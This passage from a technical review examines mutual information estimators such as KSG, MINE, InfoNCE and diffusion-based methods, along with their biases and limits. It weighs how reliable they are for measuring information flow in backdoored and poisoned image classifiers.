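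For each pair i, the formula compares the probability of a square with the probabilities of two strips. The square is centred on the pair and extends as far as its k-th neighbour. Kraskov and colleagues show that the logarithm of the probability inside such a square is, on average, exactly ψ(k) − ψ(N). The vertical strip contains everything within d_i of the pair in x, and the logarithm of its probability is about ψ(n_x + 1) − ψ(N). The horizontal strip contains everything within d_i in t, and the logarithm of its probability is about ψ(n_t + 1) − ψ(N). If x and t were unrelated, the square's probability would be the product of the strips' probabilities. Subtracting the two strip terms from the square term gives the logarithm of the ratio of the square's probability to that product, and averaging over all pairs gives the formula. With ordinary logarithms in place of ψ, each pair would contribute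 ln( kN / ((n_x + 1)(n_t + 1)) ). The digamma function ψ corrects for the randomness of small counts.

For the eight images and k = 1, the steps give:

| Image | Nearest neighbour | d_i | n_x | n_t | ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_t + 1), leaving out the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.13 | 0 | 1 | 1.000 |
| B | A | 0.13 | 1 | 1 | 2.000 |
| C | E | 0.31 | 3 | 4 | 3.917 |
| D | E | 0.17 | 1 | 1 | 2.000 |
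| E | F | 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| F | E | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 2.000 |
| G | H | 0.12 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| H | G | 0.12 | 1 | 1 | 2.000 |

The last column averages 1.865. The constants of 0.577 cancel, and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/7 = 2.593, so the estimate is 2.593 − 1.865 = 0.728 nats, which is between the results of the two grids. Using k = 2 lowers the estimate to 0.468 nats, so eight samples are far too few for a firm answer here as well.

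The main setting is k. A larger k reduces random error, but it also enlarges the squares, and the formula assumes that the density inside each square is constant. Kraskov and colleagues recommend k between 2 and 4 for most purposes. To test only whether two variables are independent, they allow values up to about half the number of samples, because in their simulations the estimator averaged zero for independent variables whatever k was, though they had no proof of this. Gao, Oh and Viswanath (2016), in *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators*, later proved that the estimator converges to the true value as the sample grows.

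The estimate also depends on the scale of the variables. Rescaling x or t leaves the true mutual information unchanged but alters which samples count as neighbours, so Kraskov and colleagues suggest first scaling both variables to unit variance. Their method failed on the raw values of one very skewed distribution but gave excellent results after they took logarithms.

Repeated values cause a different problem, since the distance to the nearest neighbour can then be zero. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astrophysics paper that uses the same estimator, warns that duplicates can cause significant bias. The warning also applies to ReLU layers, which produce many exact zeros. Kraskov and colleagues fix this by adding noise of around 10^−10, which breaks the ties without changing anything else.

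KSG tends to underestimate the mutual information between strongly related variables. Every square contains the k − 1 neighbours closer than the kth, so n_x and n_t are each at least k − 1, and the estimate cannot exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k). With 5,000 samples and k = 3, the limit is 7.59 nats.

High dimensions are a more serious obstacle. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) explain in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that if the finest detail in the distribution is a tenth of the range of each variable, two dimensions require many more than 10² samples, and ten dimensions many more than 10¹⁰. They put the practical limit of the traditional methods at around ten dimensions for x and t together.

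### Rényi entropy and HSIC as substitutes

Some researchers use similarities between samples instead of estimating probabilities. For N samples, they fill an N × N matrix M_T with the similarity of each pair of representations, usually exp(−distance²/(2w²)), where w is a width they choose. The similarity is 1 for identical representations and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. A second matrix, M_X, contains the similarities of the inputs.

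Matrix-based Rényi entropy treats the eigenvalues of such a matrix as if they were probabilities. Dividing M_T by N makes its eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_N add up to 1, and the entropy is

S_α(T) = (1/(1 − α)) ln Σ λ_i^α.

The user chooses the order α, often just above 1, where the formula approaches the ordinary entropy of the eigenvalues. For the joint entropy, the user multiplies M_X and M_T entry by entry and rescales the result in the same way. The substitute for mutual information is S_α(X) + S_α(T) − S_α(X,T).

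If two representations have a similarity of 0.5, their normalized similarity matrix has eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25. With α = 2, the entropy is −ln(0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.470 nats. It rises to ln 2 = 0.693 nats at a similarity of 0 and falls to zero at a similarity of 1. More generally, m tight, well-separated clusters of equal size give an entropy of ln m.

The width w therefore plays much the same role as the bin width, and the entropy falls from ln N when w is very small to zero when w is very large. The result, in nats, tracks geometric compression and resembles mutual information in many ways, but it is a property of the chosen similarities and does not generally converge to I(X;T) as the sample grows.

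The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) uses the same matrices differently:

HSIC = tr(M_X J M_T J) / (N − 1)².

The matrix J subtracts the average from every row and column, and the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries. The result is large when unusually similar inputs also have unusually similar representations. With a suitable similarity function, such as the Gaussian one above, the exact value of HSIC is zero only if the variables are independent. An estimate from a finite sample tends to be slightly above zero even when they are independent, so users often compare it with the value for shuffled pairs.

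HSIC measures dependence, but it does not estimate mutual information, and its values are not in nats. For example, if the similarity of two numbers is their product, HSIC is the square of the covariance between the two variables. For the eight images, it is 0.0077. Doubling every activation raises it to 0.031, although the activations carry the same information as before. A Gaussian similarity function has a similar problem unless the user adjusts its width to the scale of the data. HSIC can help to rank layers or networks on a common scale, but a value of 0.03 cannot be compared with ln 10 or any other entropy.

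Both substitutes also depend on the choice of similarity measure. If M_X compares images pixel by pixel, a small patch in one corner hardly changes M_X, even when that patch determines the network's output.

### MINE and the Donsker-Varadhan bound

Neural estimators learn which features of x and t are related. They train an auxiliary network, the critic, which takes a pair (x, t) and returns a single score g(x,t). The critic is trained to give true pairs higher scores than shuffled pairs, in which x comes from one image and t from another.

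The connection to mutual information comes from a result of Donsker and Varadhan. Let P be the distribution of true pairs and Q that of shuffled pairs. The mutual information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from Q to P, the average over true pairs of ln(P/Q). For any critic g,

I(X;T) ≥ E_P[g] − ln E_Q[e^g],

where E_P averages over true pairs and E_Q over shuffled ones.

The proof uses the critic g to reweight the shuffled pairs, giving a new distribution G = e^g Q/Z, where Z = E_Q[e^g] makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives ln(G/Q) = g − ln Z, so the right-hand side of the bound is the average of ln(G/Q) over true pairs. Subtracting it from the mutual information leaves the average of ln(P/G) over true pairs, which is a Kullback-Leibler divergence and so cannot be negative. The bound is exact when G equals P, so the best critic is ln(P/Q), the log of the ratio that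 defines mutual information, plus any constant.

*Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) turned the bound into an estimator, MINE. Each training step draws a batch of true pairs, shuffles the representations to make false pairs, computes the right-hand side of the bound, and adjusts the critic to increase it. After many steps, the value of the bound is the estimate. The logarithm of a batch average distorts the training signal, so Belghazi and colleagues replaced part of that signal with a moving average over earlier batches. The user has to choose the critic's architecture, the batch size, the learning rate, the moving average and when to stop training.

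Belghazi and colleagues proved that MINE converges to the true value given enough data and a flexible enough critic. In practice, its weak point is the second term, because e^g can have a high variance over shuffled pairs. Suppose the layer sorts images into m equally common clusters that stay distinct despite the noise, so that I(X;T) = ln m. For the ideal critic, e^g is m when a shuffled image and representation come from the same cluster, and 0 otherwise. Such a match has probability 1/m, so e^g has a mean of 1 and a variance of m − 1, or e^I − 1, which grows exponentially with the mutual information.

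With ten clusters, a batch of 128 shuffled pairs contains about 13 matches, and the average of e^g is fairly stable. With 5,000 clusters, only about one batch in 40 contains a match at all. In the other batches the average is close to zero, so its logarithm is a large negative number, and subtracting it makes the estimate far too high. *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) tested the plain Donsker-Varadhan estimator on Gaussian data with known mutual information. The estimator's mean squared error was 0.117 when the true value was 2 bits (1.39 nats), 456 at 8 bits and about 10 million at 10 bits (6.93 nats).

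A MINE estimate can be too low or too high. A poorly trained critic makes it too low because the bound is loose. Averaging over a batch makes it too high because MINE subtracts the logarithm of an average, and with only a few samples that logarithm is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true average. Poole and colleagues therefore point out that a MINE estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound, even though its underlying formula is a lower bound. A critic that has memorised which images and representations belong together also gives too high a value if the user evaluates it on its own training pairs.

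Two common variants change the second term. The NWJ estimator (Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan) uses E_P[g] − E_Q[e^(g−1)]. This has no logarithm, so it remains a true lower bound on average, but its variance is also high. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) proposed SMILE, which limits the critic's scores to between −τ and τ before taking the exponential. A smaller τ reduces the estimate's variance but increases its bias.

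### InfoNCE and the ln K ceiling

InfoNCE also trains a critic, but on a multiple-choice task. It comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who designed it mainly for learning useful representations. The critic receives one representation t and K candidate images. One of them produced t, and the other K − 1, called negatives, are random draws from the same data. The critic scores every candidate, and the scores become probabilities:

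q(x_i) = e^g(x_i,t) / Σ_j e^g(x_j,t).

The loss L is the average of −ln q for the true partner. Guessing at random gives q = 1/K and a loss of ln K. The estimate measures how much better than guessing the critic does:

I_NCE = ln K − L.

With four candidates, a critic that always gives the true partner a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.357, so the estimate is 1.386 − 0.357 = 1.03 nats. A critic that always gives all four candidates equal probability produces an estimate of zero.

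No probability exceeds 1, so −ln q and L are never negative, and I_NCE cannot exceed ln K. Even a perfect critic only picks one candidate out of K, which takes ln K nats. A test with four candidates would therefore not reveal whether the layer could identify an image among a million.

The estimate is also a lower bound on the mutual information. Before the critic scores the candidates, the uncertainty about the true partner's position is ln K. Afterwards, it is at most L, since a critic cannot on average predict better than the true probabilities allow. So ln K − L is at most the information that t and the candidates provide about the position. That information cannot exceed I(X;T), because only its relationship to t distinguishes the true partner from the negatives. Van den Oord and colleagues' derivation relied on an approximation, and Poole and colleagues gave the first full proof. The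 proof requires the negatives to be independent draws from the distribution of X. If they are not, the estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound, as *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019) explains.

The estimate falls short well before it reaches the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, derived a sharper limit. In nats, it is

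I_NCE ≤ I − ln(1 + (e^I − 1)/K),

which is below the true value I for every finite K, unless I is zero. For a true value of 2 bits, InfoNCE can reach at most 1.19 bits with 4 candidates and 1.93 bits with 64.

Liu and colleagues used InfoNCE for their measurements of backdoored networks, with 512 negatives for I(X;T) and 256 for I(T;Y_pred). Counting the true partner, the ceilings are ln 513 = 6.24 nats and ln 257 = 5.55 nats. For K = 513, the sharper limit works out as follows:

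| True I(X;T), in nats | Highest possible InfoNCE value on average |
|---|---|
| 2.30 (ten clusters) | 2.29 |
| 4.00 | 3.90 |
| 6.00 | 5.42 |
| 8.52 (5,000 distinguishable images) | 6.14 |
| 10.00 | 6.22 |

Low values are hardly affected, but high values give estimates that are close together. If the true value fell from 10 to 8.52 nats during training, the highest possible estimate would fall by only 0.08 nats, and random error could easily hide that drop.

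Liu and colleagues' printed InfoNCE formula omits the ln K term. Without it, every I(X;T) estimate would be about 6.24 nats lower and every I(T;Y_pred) estimate about 5.55 nats lower, so the two could no longer be compared. Their code probably includes the term, since their estimate of the information between trigger and label came within 1% of the exact 0.194 nats.

InfoNCE is biased but more stable than MINE. The largest score appears in both the numerator and the denominator of q, so one extreme pair cannot dominate the result as it can in MINE. The main setting is K, and larger values require more computation. The amount of computation also depends on the critic. A joint critic processes x and t together, so it must run once for every combination. A separable critic turns x and t into two short vectors and multiplies them. It processes each image and each representation only once, but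 it may miss complicated relationships.

Poole and colleagues raise the ceiling to ln(K/α) by combining InfoNCE with NWJ using a weight α between 0 and 1, but this also increases the variance. Ryu and colleagues add another possible answer to the multiple-choice task, that none of the candidates is the true partner. In ordinary InfoNCE, adding the same amount to all the scores for a given t changes nothing, so the critic learns the ratio p(x,t)/(p(x)p(t)) only up to an unknown factor. The extra answer determines that factor, so averaging the logarithm of the learned ratio over true pairs gives an estimate with much less bias.

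The number of samples also limits the estimate. Ryu and colleagues cite a result by McAllester and Stratos that a lower bound on mutual information computed from N samples can be no larger than about ln N if it must hold with high probability for every possible distribution. A larger K or a better critic cannot overcome this limit. An estimator can give higher values only if it relies on assumptions about the data or gives up the guarantee.

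### Slicing, compression and generative models

Another way to handle high dimensions is to reduce them. Sliced mutual information, which Goldfeld and Greenewald proposed in 2021, projects x and t each onto a random direction, so that each becomes a single number. The user estimates the mutual information between the two numbers, for example with KSG, repeats this for many pairs of directions and averages the results. The user must choose the number of directions and the estimator for each slice.

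Every slice is a processed version of the data, so by the data processing inequality neither its mutual information nor the average over slices can exceed I(X;T). The average can be far smaller. Suppose a layer has 512 independent Gaussian units of equal variance, and a variable is an exact copy of one of them. The mutual information between the layer and that variable is infinite, but a random direction through the layer mixes the copied unit with the 511 others, so the average slice has only about 0.001 nats. Selecting the copied unit before slicing would raise the sliced value enormously, so sliced mutual information does not itself obey the data processing inequality. It is a separate measure of dependence, and a trigger that affects only a few units could have almost no effect on it.

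One can first train a network to compress x and t into short vectors, then estimate the mutual information between those vectors. This processing cannot increase the true mutual information, but the estimate can still be too high if the final estimator is biased upwards. Abdelaleem and colleagues note that compressing x and t separately can discard the signal they share, so they prefer to train both compressions together inside a separable critic, which favours the features that x and t have in common.

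They argue that the number of samples required then depends on the number of dimensions in which x and t are related, not the number of pixels or units. In synthetic tests with ten shared dimensions hidden in 500, they report reliable estimates, in some cases from as few as 256 samples. Their procedure stops training the critic before the estimate diverges, repeats the estimate on smaller subsets of the data, and extrapolates the trend to an infinite sample. An irregular trend is a sign that the estimate is unreliable. If x and t are related in hundreds of independent ways, the method needs too many samples to work.

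Flow-based estimators use networks that can be run backwards without loss, called normalizing flows. One flow transforms x and another transforms t, each into a variable with a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. The transformations are reversible, so I(X;T) stays the same. If the transformed variables are also jointly Gaussian, a formula gives the answer from their covariance matrices:

I = ½ ln( det Σ_X det Σ_T / det Σ_XT ).

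If each variable is Gaussian on its own but their relationship is more complicated, this formula underestimates the mutual information, because a Gaussian has the highest joint entropy for a given covariance. More flexible versions allow other relationships, but Foresti and colleagues explain that the user must still choose a family simple enough to calculate with. Abdelaleem and colleagues add that reversible transformations keep the full number of dimensions, so they do not reduce the number of samples required.

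Diffusion-based estimators, such as MINDE, gradually add noise to true pairs and to shuffled pairs until both are pure noise. At each noise level, a network learns the score, the direction in which the probability of a noisy pair rises fastest. If x and t are unrelated, the scores for true and shuffled pairs are identical. Otherwise they differ, and the squared difference, weighted and summed over all noise levels, gives the mutual information. Foresti and colleagues note that these estimators avoid the saturation that affects critics at high values and do not require a simple family of distributions. However, they require training a full diffusion model, which takes a lot of data and computation, and errors in the learned scores can make the estimate too high or too low.

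## How far the choice of estimator changes the answer

Different estimators can give values that differ by several nats for the same data. The true value is unknown for a trained network, so researchers test estimators on artificial data whose mutual information is known. Liu and colleagues applied only one estimator to backdoored networks, and these tests show how far to trust it.

### Tests against known values

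Foresti and colleagues compared seven estimators. Two use nearest neighbours (KSG and a related method, WKL), three train a critic (MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE), and two are versions of the diffusion-based MINDE. They built some of the test data from variables whose mutual information follows from a formula, such as correlated Gaussians, and sometimes passed each variable through a reversible transformation, which makes the mutual information harder to estimate without changing it. They built the rest from real images by drawing two related labels or brightness levels and picking a random image to match each. For example, two MNIST digits that share only their class have a mutual information of ln 10 = 2.30 nats.

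One series of tests used 100,000 samples and added 2 nats for every dimension of x and t. For correlated Gaussians, the average estimates over ten runs, in nats, were:

| Dimensions of x and of t | True value | InfoNCE | MINE | KSG | MINDE (conditional version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.58 | 3.87 | 4.00 | 3.92 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.95 | 6.66 | 7.38 | 7.81 |
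| 8 | 16 | 6.24 | 9.74 | 8.93 | 15.66 |
| 16 | 32 | 6.24 | 9.81 | 8.14 | 31.00 |
| 64 | 128 | 6.24 | 9.51 | 4.95 | 99.58 |

The estimates agree to within half a nat when the true mutual information is at most 4 nats, but they diverge above that. InfoNCE levels off at 6.24 nats (ln 512), its upper limit with 512 candidates. KSG's estimate falls from 8.93 to 4.95 nats as the true value rises from 16 to 128, so it ranks the datasets in the wrong order. WKL is closer on average, but its estimates have a standard deviation of about 17 nats when the true value is 16.

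Nearest-neighbour methods also failed on raw images, because computing the distances took too long. The number of dimensions was the obstacle, since KSG was wrong by at most 0.01 nats once a trained network had reduced each CIFAR-10 image to 16 numbers. Critic-based estimators also did badly on raw images. On MNIST pairs with a true value of 2.30 nats, MINE was wrong by 0.40 nats and NWJ by 1.36, and InfoNCE with a joint critic did not finish in time. On CIFAR-10 images, the critic-based estimators failed completely, but their errors were at most 0.05 nats on 512 features from a trained ResNet. A critic could in principle learn to extract such features itself, but the critics in these tests did not.

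High mutual information is hard to estimate for a more basic reason, which is that it takes many samples. Suppose t records which of n equal intervals x falls into, so the mutual information I is ln n. Seeing every interval once takes at least n = e^I samples. That is 10 samples for 2.30 nats, 5,000 for 8.52 nats and nearly 9 million for 16 nats. Foresti and colleagues conclude that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the true mutual information for any estimator that assumes nothing about the distribution.

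McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved the related rule that a guaranteed lower bound from N samples can grow no faster than ln N, so doubling the limit requires squaring the number of samples. For example, if a variable has N² equally likely values, N draws contain no repeats about 61% of the time. A sample without repeats therefore cannot rule out an entropy of only 2 ln N, even if the variable has infinitely many values.

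MINDE reached almost 100 nats from 100,000 samples, although ln 100,000 is 11.5. It offers no such guarantee, and it relies on the data being smooth enough for a network to learn their scores. With too few samples, it overestimates mutual information, whereas InfoNCE underestimates it. For a true value of 8 nats in four dimensions, MINDE gave 360 nats from 100 samples, 29 from 1,000 and 8.1 from 10,000.

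The estimate also depends on the shape of the data's distribution. Foresti and colleagues transformed each coordinate of the Gaussian data so that its values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, which leaves the mutual information at 8 nats. With 100,000 samples, InfoNCE gave similar results for the Gaussian and transformed versions, 5.95 and 5.86 nats. With 316 samples, it gave 4.84 and 0.66 nats, so a researcher comparing the two would have found a false difference of more than 4 nats. KSG gave 4.29 and 3.92 nats for the same two datasets, so checking with a second estimator would have revealed the mistake.

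Even low mutual information can be hard to estimate. At a true value of 3 nats, the average error of InfoNCE was 0.06 nats on Gaussian data but 1.72 nats after a reversible transformation bent the data into an S-shaped curve. The error was 1.02 nats in a test where x and t often took the same uninformative value and otherwise shared a lot of information. A poisoned target class could have a similar structure if its triggered images all had nearly the same representation while its clean images stayed distinct.

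### A condition for high-dimensional data

Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that critics can work with far more dimensions if x and t are related in only a few of them. In their main test, two fixed random networks turned ten pairs of correlated numbers, which shared 4 bits (2.77 nats) in total, into 500 numbers on each side. InfoNCE estimated the information well. When they spread the same 2.77 nats over 100 pairs, InfoNCE recovered only part of it even with about 100,000 samples, and with 500 pairs it never gave a reliable estimate. The correlation within each pair had dropped from about 0.65 to 0.23 with 100 pairs and 0.11 with 500, which is hard to tell from chance. In a simplified Gaussian model, the number of samples needed to detect any relationship grows roughly as K²/I, where K is the number of pairs.

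Other estimators did much worse on the ten-pair data. KSG gave between 0.7 and 1.9 nats, depending on the number of neighbours. A method that compressed x and t separately gave 1.1 nats from 16,384 samples. The two versions of MINDE gave 91 and 285 nats from the same number of samples, although MINDE was the best estimator on Foresti and colleagues' large Gaussian problems. No estimator is best on every kind of data, and an estimator's accuracy on one kind is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

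The protocol that Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend therefore includes tests that a user can run without knowing the answer:

1. While the critic trains, track the estimate on held-out pairs. Stop where it peaks, and report the estimate on the training pairs at that point. The training estimate alone gives no warning when it passes the true value.
2. Give a separable critic longer output vectors until the estimate stops rising.
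3. Split the data into γ equal parts, for every γ from 1 to 10, and average the estimates from the parts. Plot these averages against γ and fit a quadratic curve. If the coefficient of γ² is more than a tenth of the coefficient of γ, drop the largest γ and fit again. If the range shrinks to five or fewer, report that the estimate is unreliable. Otherwise, fit a straight line and extend it to γ = 0, which stands for an infinite dataset.
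4. Compare InfoNCE with SMILE. A large disagreement suggests overfitting or a true value too high for InfoNCE.

With these steps, InfoNCE gave 2.84 ± 0.14 nats from 256 samples and 2.56 ± 0.07 from 16,384, against the true 2.77.

The third step detects errors that change with the number of samples, but it misses constant ones. When Abdelaleem and colleagues applied the step to a different critic-based method, 16,384 samples gave a nearly straight line and an estimate of 2.43 ± 0.04 nats, which is precise but too low. With 256 samples, the same method satisfied the curvature rule and gave 0.79 nats. Only the poor fit at large γ revealed the problem, so they added a check that the points scatter evenly around the line.

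Natural images need more data than these synthetic examples. With a critic trained from scratch on pairs of noisy CIFAR-10 images from the same class, the estimate was still rising at around 100,000 pairs. A single CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 training images. When the critic instead received features from a ResNet already trained on such images, the estimate quickly settled at about 2.1 nats. Estimating I(X;T) is different because T is a summary computed from the image itself, but the critic must still find the relevant features among 3,072 pixel values.

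### The Gaussian test behind the choice of InfoNCE

Liu and colleagues used a Gaussian test to choose between two estimators, MINE and InfoNCE. They drew five independent numbers Y, each with variance 3, and made X by adding noise with variance 0.5 to the first three. Each of the three contributes ½ ln(1 + 3/0.5), so the true mutual information is 1.5 ln 7 = 2.92 nats. Both estimators' critic networks had the same layers and trained for 300 passes through the data. InfoNCE, with 256 negatives, settled closer to the true value and fluctuated less than MINE.

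It is not entirely clear from the notation whether 3 and 0.5 are variances or standard deviations. They are more likely variances, because the InfoNCE estimate came close to the true value. If they were standard deviations, the true value would be 5.42 nats, so near InfoNCE's ceiling of 5.55 for 256 negatives that the estimate should have fallen clearly short.

The test would expose a faulty program or an unstable critic. It is weak evidence about which estimator will work on images, because X and Y have eight dimensions in total and their relationship is Gaussian, the easiest case in Foresti and colleagues' benchmark. In that benchmark, at 3 nats of mutual information, InfoNCE and MINE had almost equal errors on Gaussian data (0.06 and 0.05 nats). On the S-shaped data, MINE's error was 1.16 nats, compared with 1.72 for InfoNCE.

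For the backdoored networks, Liu and colleagues used a fully connected critic with hidden layers of 128 units. They trained it for at most 350 passes to estimate I(X;T) and 250 to estimate I(T;Y_pred), stopping early once the changes fell below 0.01. They describe no compression of the images beforehand, no held-out pairs for the critic and no repetition on smaller subsets. They report curves for backdoored networks from InfoNCE alone, so their study does not show whether another estimator, such as MINE, would produce the same curves.

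### What the validation checks can catch

Liu and colleagues also checked InfoNCE on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned by the Blend attack. B is again 1 for an image with the trigger and 0 for one without:

| Quantity | Estimate, in nats | Value for comparison, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;B), image and trigger | 0.3208 | at most 0.3251 |
| I(B;Y), trigger and training label | 0.1929 | exactly 0.1936 |
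| I(B;Y_pred), trigger and predicted probabilities | 0.3025 | at most 0.3251 |
| I(X;Y_pred), image and predicted probabilities | about 1.9 | at least 1.326 |

The first check is the most informative because one of the variables is a full image. If the trigger is always recognisable, the true value equals the upper bound. The estimate is only 1.3% below that bound, so the critic detected the trigger among the pixels. However, Liu and colleagues report this check only for Blend, which changes the whole image. A fully connected critic might be worse at detecting the slight warping of WaNet or the faint frequency changes of FTrojan.

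The second check uses one variable with two values and another with ten. Counting would give their mutual information exactly, so the check mainly tests the program. It would reveal a missing constant, such as ln K, or a critic that had failed to train.

There is no exact value to compare with the third estimate. It is well above I(B;Y), which is possible because Y_pred contains probabilities as well as the winning class. A clean image of class 0 and a triggered image may both receive the label 0, but with different probabilities. The estimate of 0.30 nats is close to the maximum, which suggests that these differences reveal the trigger in most cases, but it does not confirm that the estimator is accurate.

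All three values are near 0.3 nats or below, and no mutual information with B can exceed ln 2 = 0.69 nats. To estimate these values, the critic only has to separate two groups, whereas for I(X;T) it may have to match thousands of individual images to their representations. An estimator can therefore work well for B and still fail for I(X;T).

The lower limit of 1.326 nats for I(X;Y_pred) comes from Fano's inequality, which gives the least information a classifier needs to reach a given accuracy. Liu and colleagues calculated it for a network with an observed accuracy of 80%. After a prediction, the uncertainty about whether it is correct is at most 0.500 nats, and the uncertainty about which of the nine other labels is right if the prediction is wrong adds at most 0.2 ln 9 = 0.439 nats. Subtracting both from the label entropy of 2.266 nats gives 1.326.

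Any estimate above that limit passes, even one that is far too high. The limit also depends heavily on the accuracy. Liu and colleagues report elsewhere that their modified ResNet-18 has a test accuracy above 90%. At 90% the limit would be 1.72 nats, below the estimate of 1.9. At 95% it would be 1.96 nats, so the estimate would be too low.

Liu and colleagues' last check uses the data processing inequality. The predictions are computed from the representation, so I(X;Y_pred) cannot exceed I(X;T), and their estimates satisfied this bound throughout training. Estimates can violate it, as binned ones did in Geiger's example, so a violation would have revealed an error. Passing the check shows much less, since the estimates would still satisfy the bound if every estimate of I(X;T) were doubled. The inequality also implies that I(X;Y_pred) cannot exceed I(T;Y_pred), but they do not report that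 comparison.

### Whether the curves could have reached the ceiling

None of these checks comes close to the InfoNCE ceilings, which are 6.24 nats for I(X;T) and 5.55 nats for I(T;Y_pred). Both ceilings are below 8.52 nats, the value for 5,000 fully distinguishable images.

The estimates of I(X;T) do not seem to have stayed at the ceiling throughout training. In the BadNets experiment, the estimate rose and then fell. When Liu and colleagues reduced the noise from 0.4 to 0.2, the estimates were higher, so the estimates at 0.4 had been below the ceiling. With the Blend attack, I(X;T) for triggered images was close to zero by the end of training. These results do not establish how close the peaks came to the ceiling.

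The distance from the InfoNCE ceiling matters because large differences in mutual information produce only small differences in the estimate near it. If the early peak lies near the ceiling, the later compression may be much larger than the curve shows. The curves for clean and triggered images could also nearly coincide if both are near the ceiling, even when the true values differ by a nat or more.

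### Four estimators on unlearnable examples

The closest thing to a direct comparison of estimators on poisoned data concerns a different kind of poisoning. Unlearnable examples are training images with small changes that make them useless for training: a network that learns from them performs badly on ordinary images. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, measured the mutual information between the features that a network computes from clean images and from the poisoned versions. They first sliced the features, reducing them to single numbers along random directions, and then applied a histogram estimator. The main results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

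| Change to the training images | Test accuracy | Estimated mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 0.7122 |
| Random noise | 94.11% | 0.6747 |
| EM (noise that minimises the training error) | 24.17% | 0.6400 |
| TUE | 11.25% | 0.6094 |
| AP | 11.21% | 0.5871 |
| AR (autoregressive noise) | 17.41% | 0.5622 |
| MI-UE (designed to reduce mutual information) | 9.95% | 0.4969 |

Four other methods had values between 0.57 and 0.63. Every effective method had a lower value than random noise, and the method designed to reduce mutual information had the lowest.

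Zhu and colleagues then repeated the measurement with a kernel density estimate, a nearest-neighbour estimator and MINE. The estimates differed, but the overall pattern was the same. Clean data and a poisoning method that does not work under ordinary training had high estimates, effective methods had lower ones, and MI-UE had the lowest with all four estimators.

This agreement is useful but limited, because all four estimators worked on the same kind of sliced features. Slicing reduces each variable to a single number, which makes mutual information easy for all four to estimate. The comparison shows that the estimators are interchangeable once the features are sliced. It does not test the slicing itself, which can miss a relationship confined to a few units, or show how the estimators would compare on unsliced features.

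Zhu and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.78 between the drop in mutual information and the drop in accuracy across ten kinds of change. This correlation uses only the histogram estimator, so it does not measure agreement between estimators. Much of it comes from the two extremes, random noise and MI-UE. Among the other eight, the correlation is 0.57.

The table shows that similar small gaps in estimated mutual information can accompany very different changes in accuracy. Random noise lowered the estimate by 0.0375 and accuracy by 0.34 percentage points. Replacing random noise with EM lowered the estimate by a further 0.0347, but accuracy by 70 points. Among the effective methods, AR had lower mutual information than AP but lowered accuracy less.

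### Claims that depend on the estimator

The unlearnable examples suggest that the order of clearly separated groups can stay the same when the estimator changes. The Gaussian tests support this for values up to about 4 nats, where every method in the table showed a gap of 2 nats. However, KSG reversed the order when the number of dimensions grew, and InfoNCE produced a false gap of 4 nats when there were few samples. A comparison between triggered and clean images is most trustworthy when both sets contain the same number of images and a second estimator of a different kind gives the same order.

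Absolute values are much less reliable. On the ten-pair data of Abdelaleem and colleagues, estimates from published methods ranged from less than half the true value to a hundred times as much. This matters when comparing estimates with the threshold of ln 10 = 2.30 nats, the least information a layer must have about triggered images if their source class is fully recoverable. InfoNCE is a lower bound on average, so an estimate clearly above 2.30 nats is good evidence that the true value is too, provided the critic has not memorised its training pairs. An estimate below 2.30 nats is weaker evidence that the class has been lost, because the critic may have failed to capture some of the information.

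Small gaps between attacks are the least reliable. A gap of a few tenths of a nat is no larger than the errors InfoNCE made on Gaussian data with 100,000 samples, and it could come from differences in the shape of the two sets of representations.

The number of images is a particular concern at low poisoning ratios. At 10%, there are 5,000 triggered images, about as many as the clean ones in each class. At 1%, there are only 500, compared with 4,950 clean ones in each class. Liu and colleagues found values of I(X;T) near zero for some attacks at this ratio, which might reflect the network, the shortage of samples or both. Running the same estimator on 500 clean images from one class would help to separate these explanations. If it also gave a value near zero, we could infer little about the backdoor from the low result for triggered images.

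## Which variables and which samples to compare when some data are poisoned

Even a perfect estimate of mutual information depends on which two variables the researcher compares and which images they include. In a poisoned dataset, either choice can hide a backdoor or create a difference unrelated to the trigger.

### Measuring one class at a time

Researchers usually estimate mutual information over a whole dataset. Triggered images are only a small part of a poisoned dataset, so they have little effect on the result. In the CIFAR-10 example, 5,000 of the 50,000 images are triggered. Two networks could treat the clean images identically but differ on the triggered ones. In the first, the representation of a triggered image reveals only its source class, so I(X;T) over the triggered images is ln 10 = 2.30 nats. The second gives all triggered images the same representation, so I(X;T) over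 them is zero. If both networks separate triggered from clean images equally well, their whole-dataset values differ by only a tenth of 2.30, or 0.23 nats. At a poisoning ratio of 1%, the difference is 0.023 nats, which would be too small to distinguish from estimation error.

Liu and colleagues therefore train each network on the whole poisoned dataset but estimate mutual information within one class at a time. The target class, class 0, contains both backdoored and clean images, so they measure four sets:

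- the backdoored samples (5,000 images in the example)
- the clean samples of class 0 (4,500 images)
- a mix of these two in their original proportions, cut down to the size of the other classes
- the clean samples of other classes, such as classes 1 and 2 (4,500 images each)

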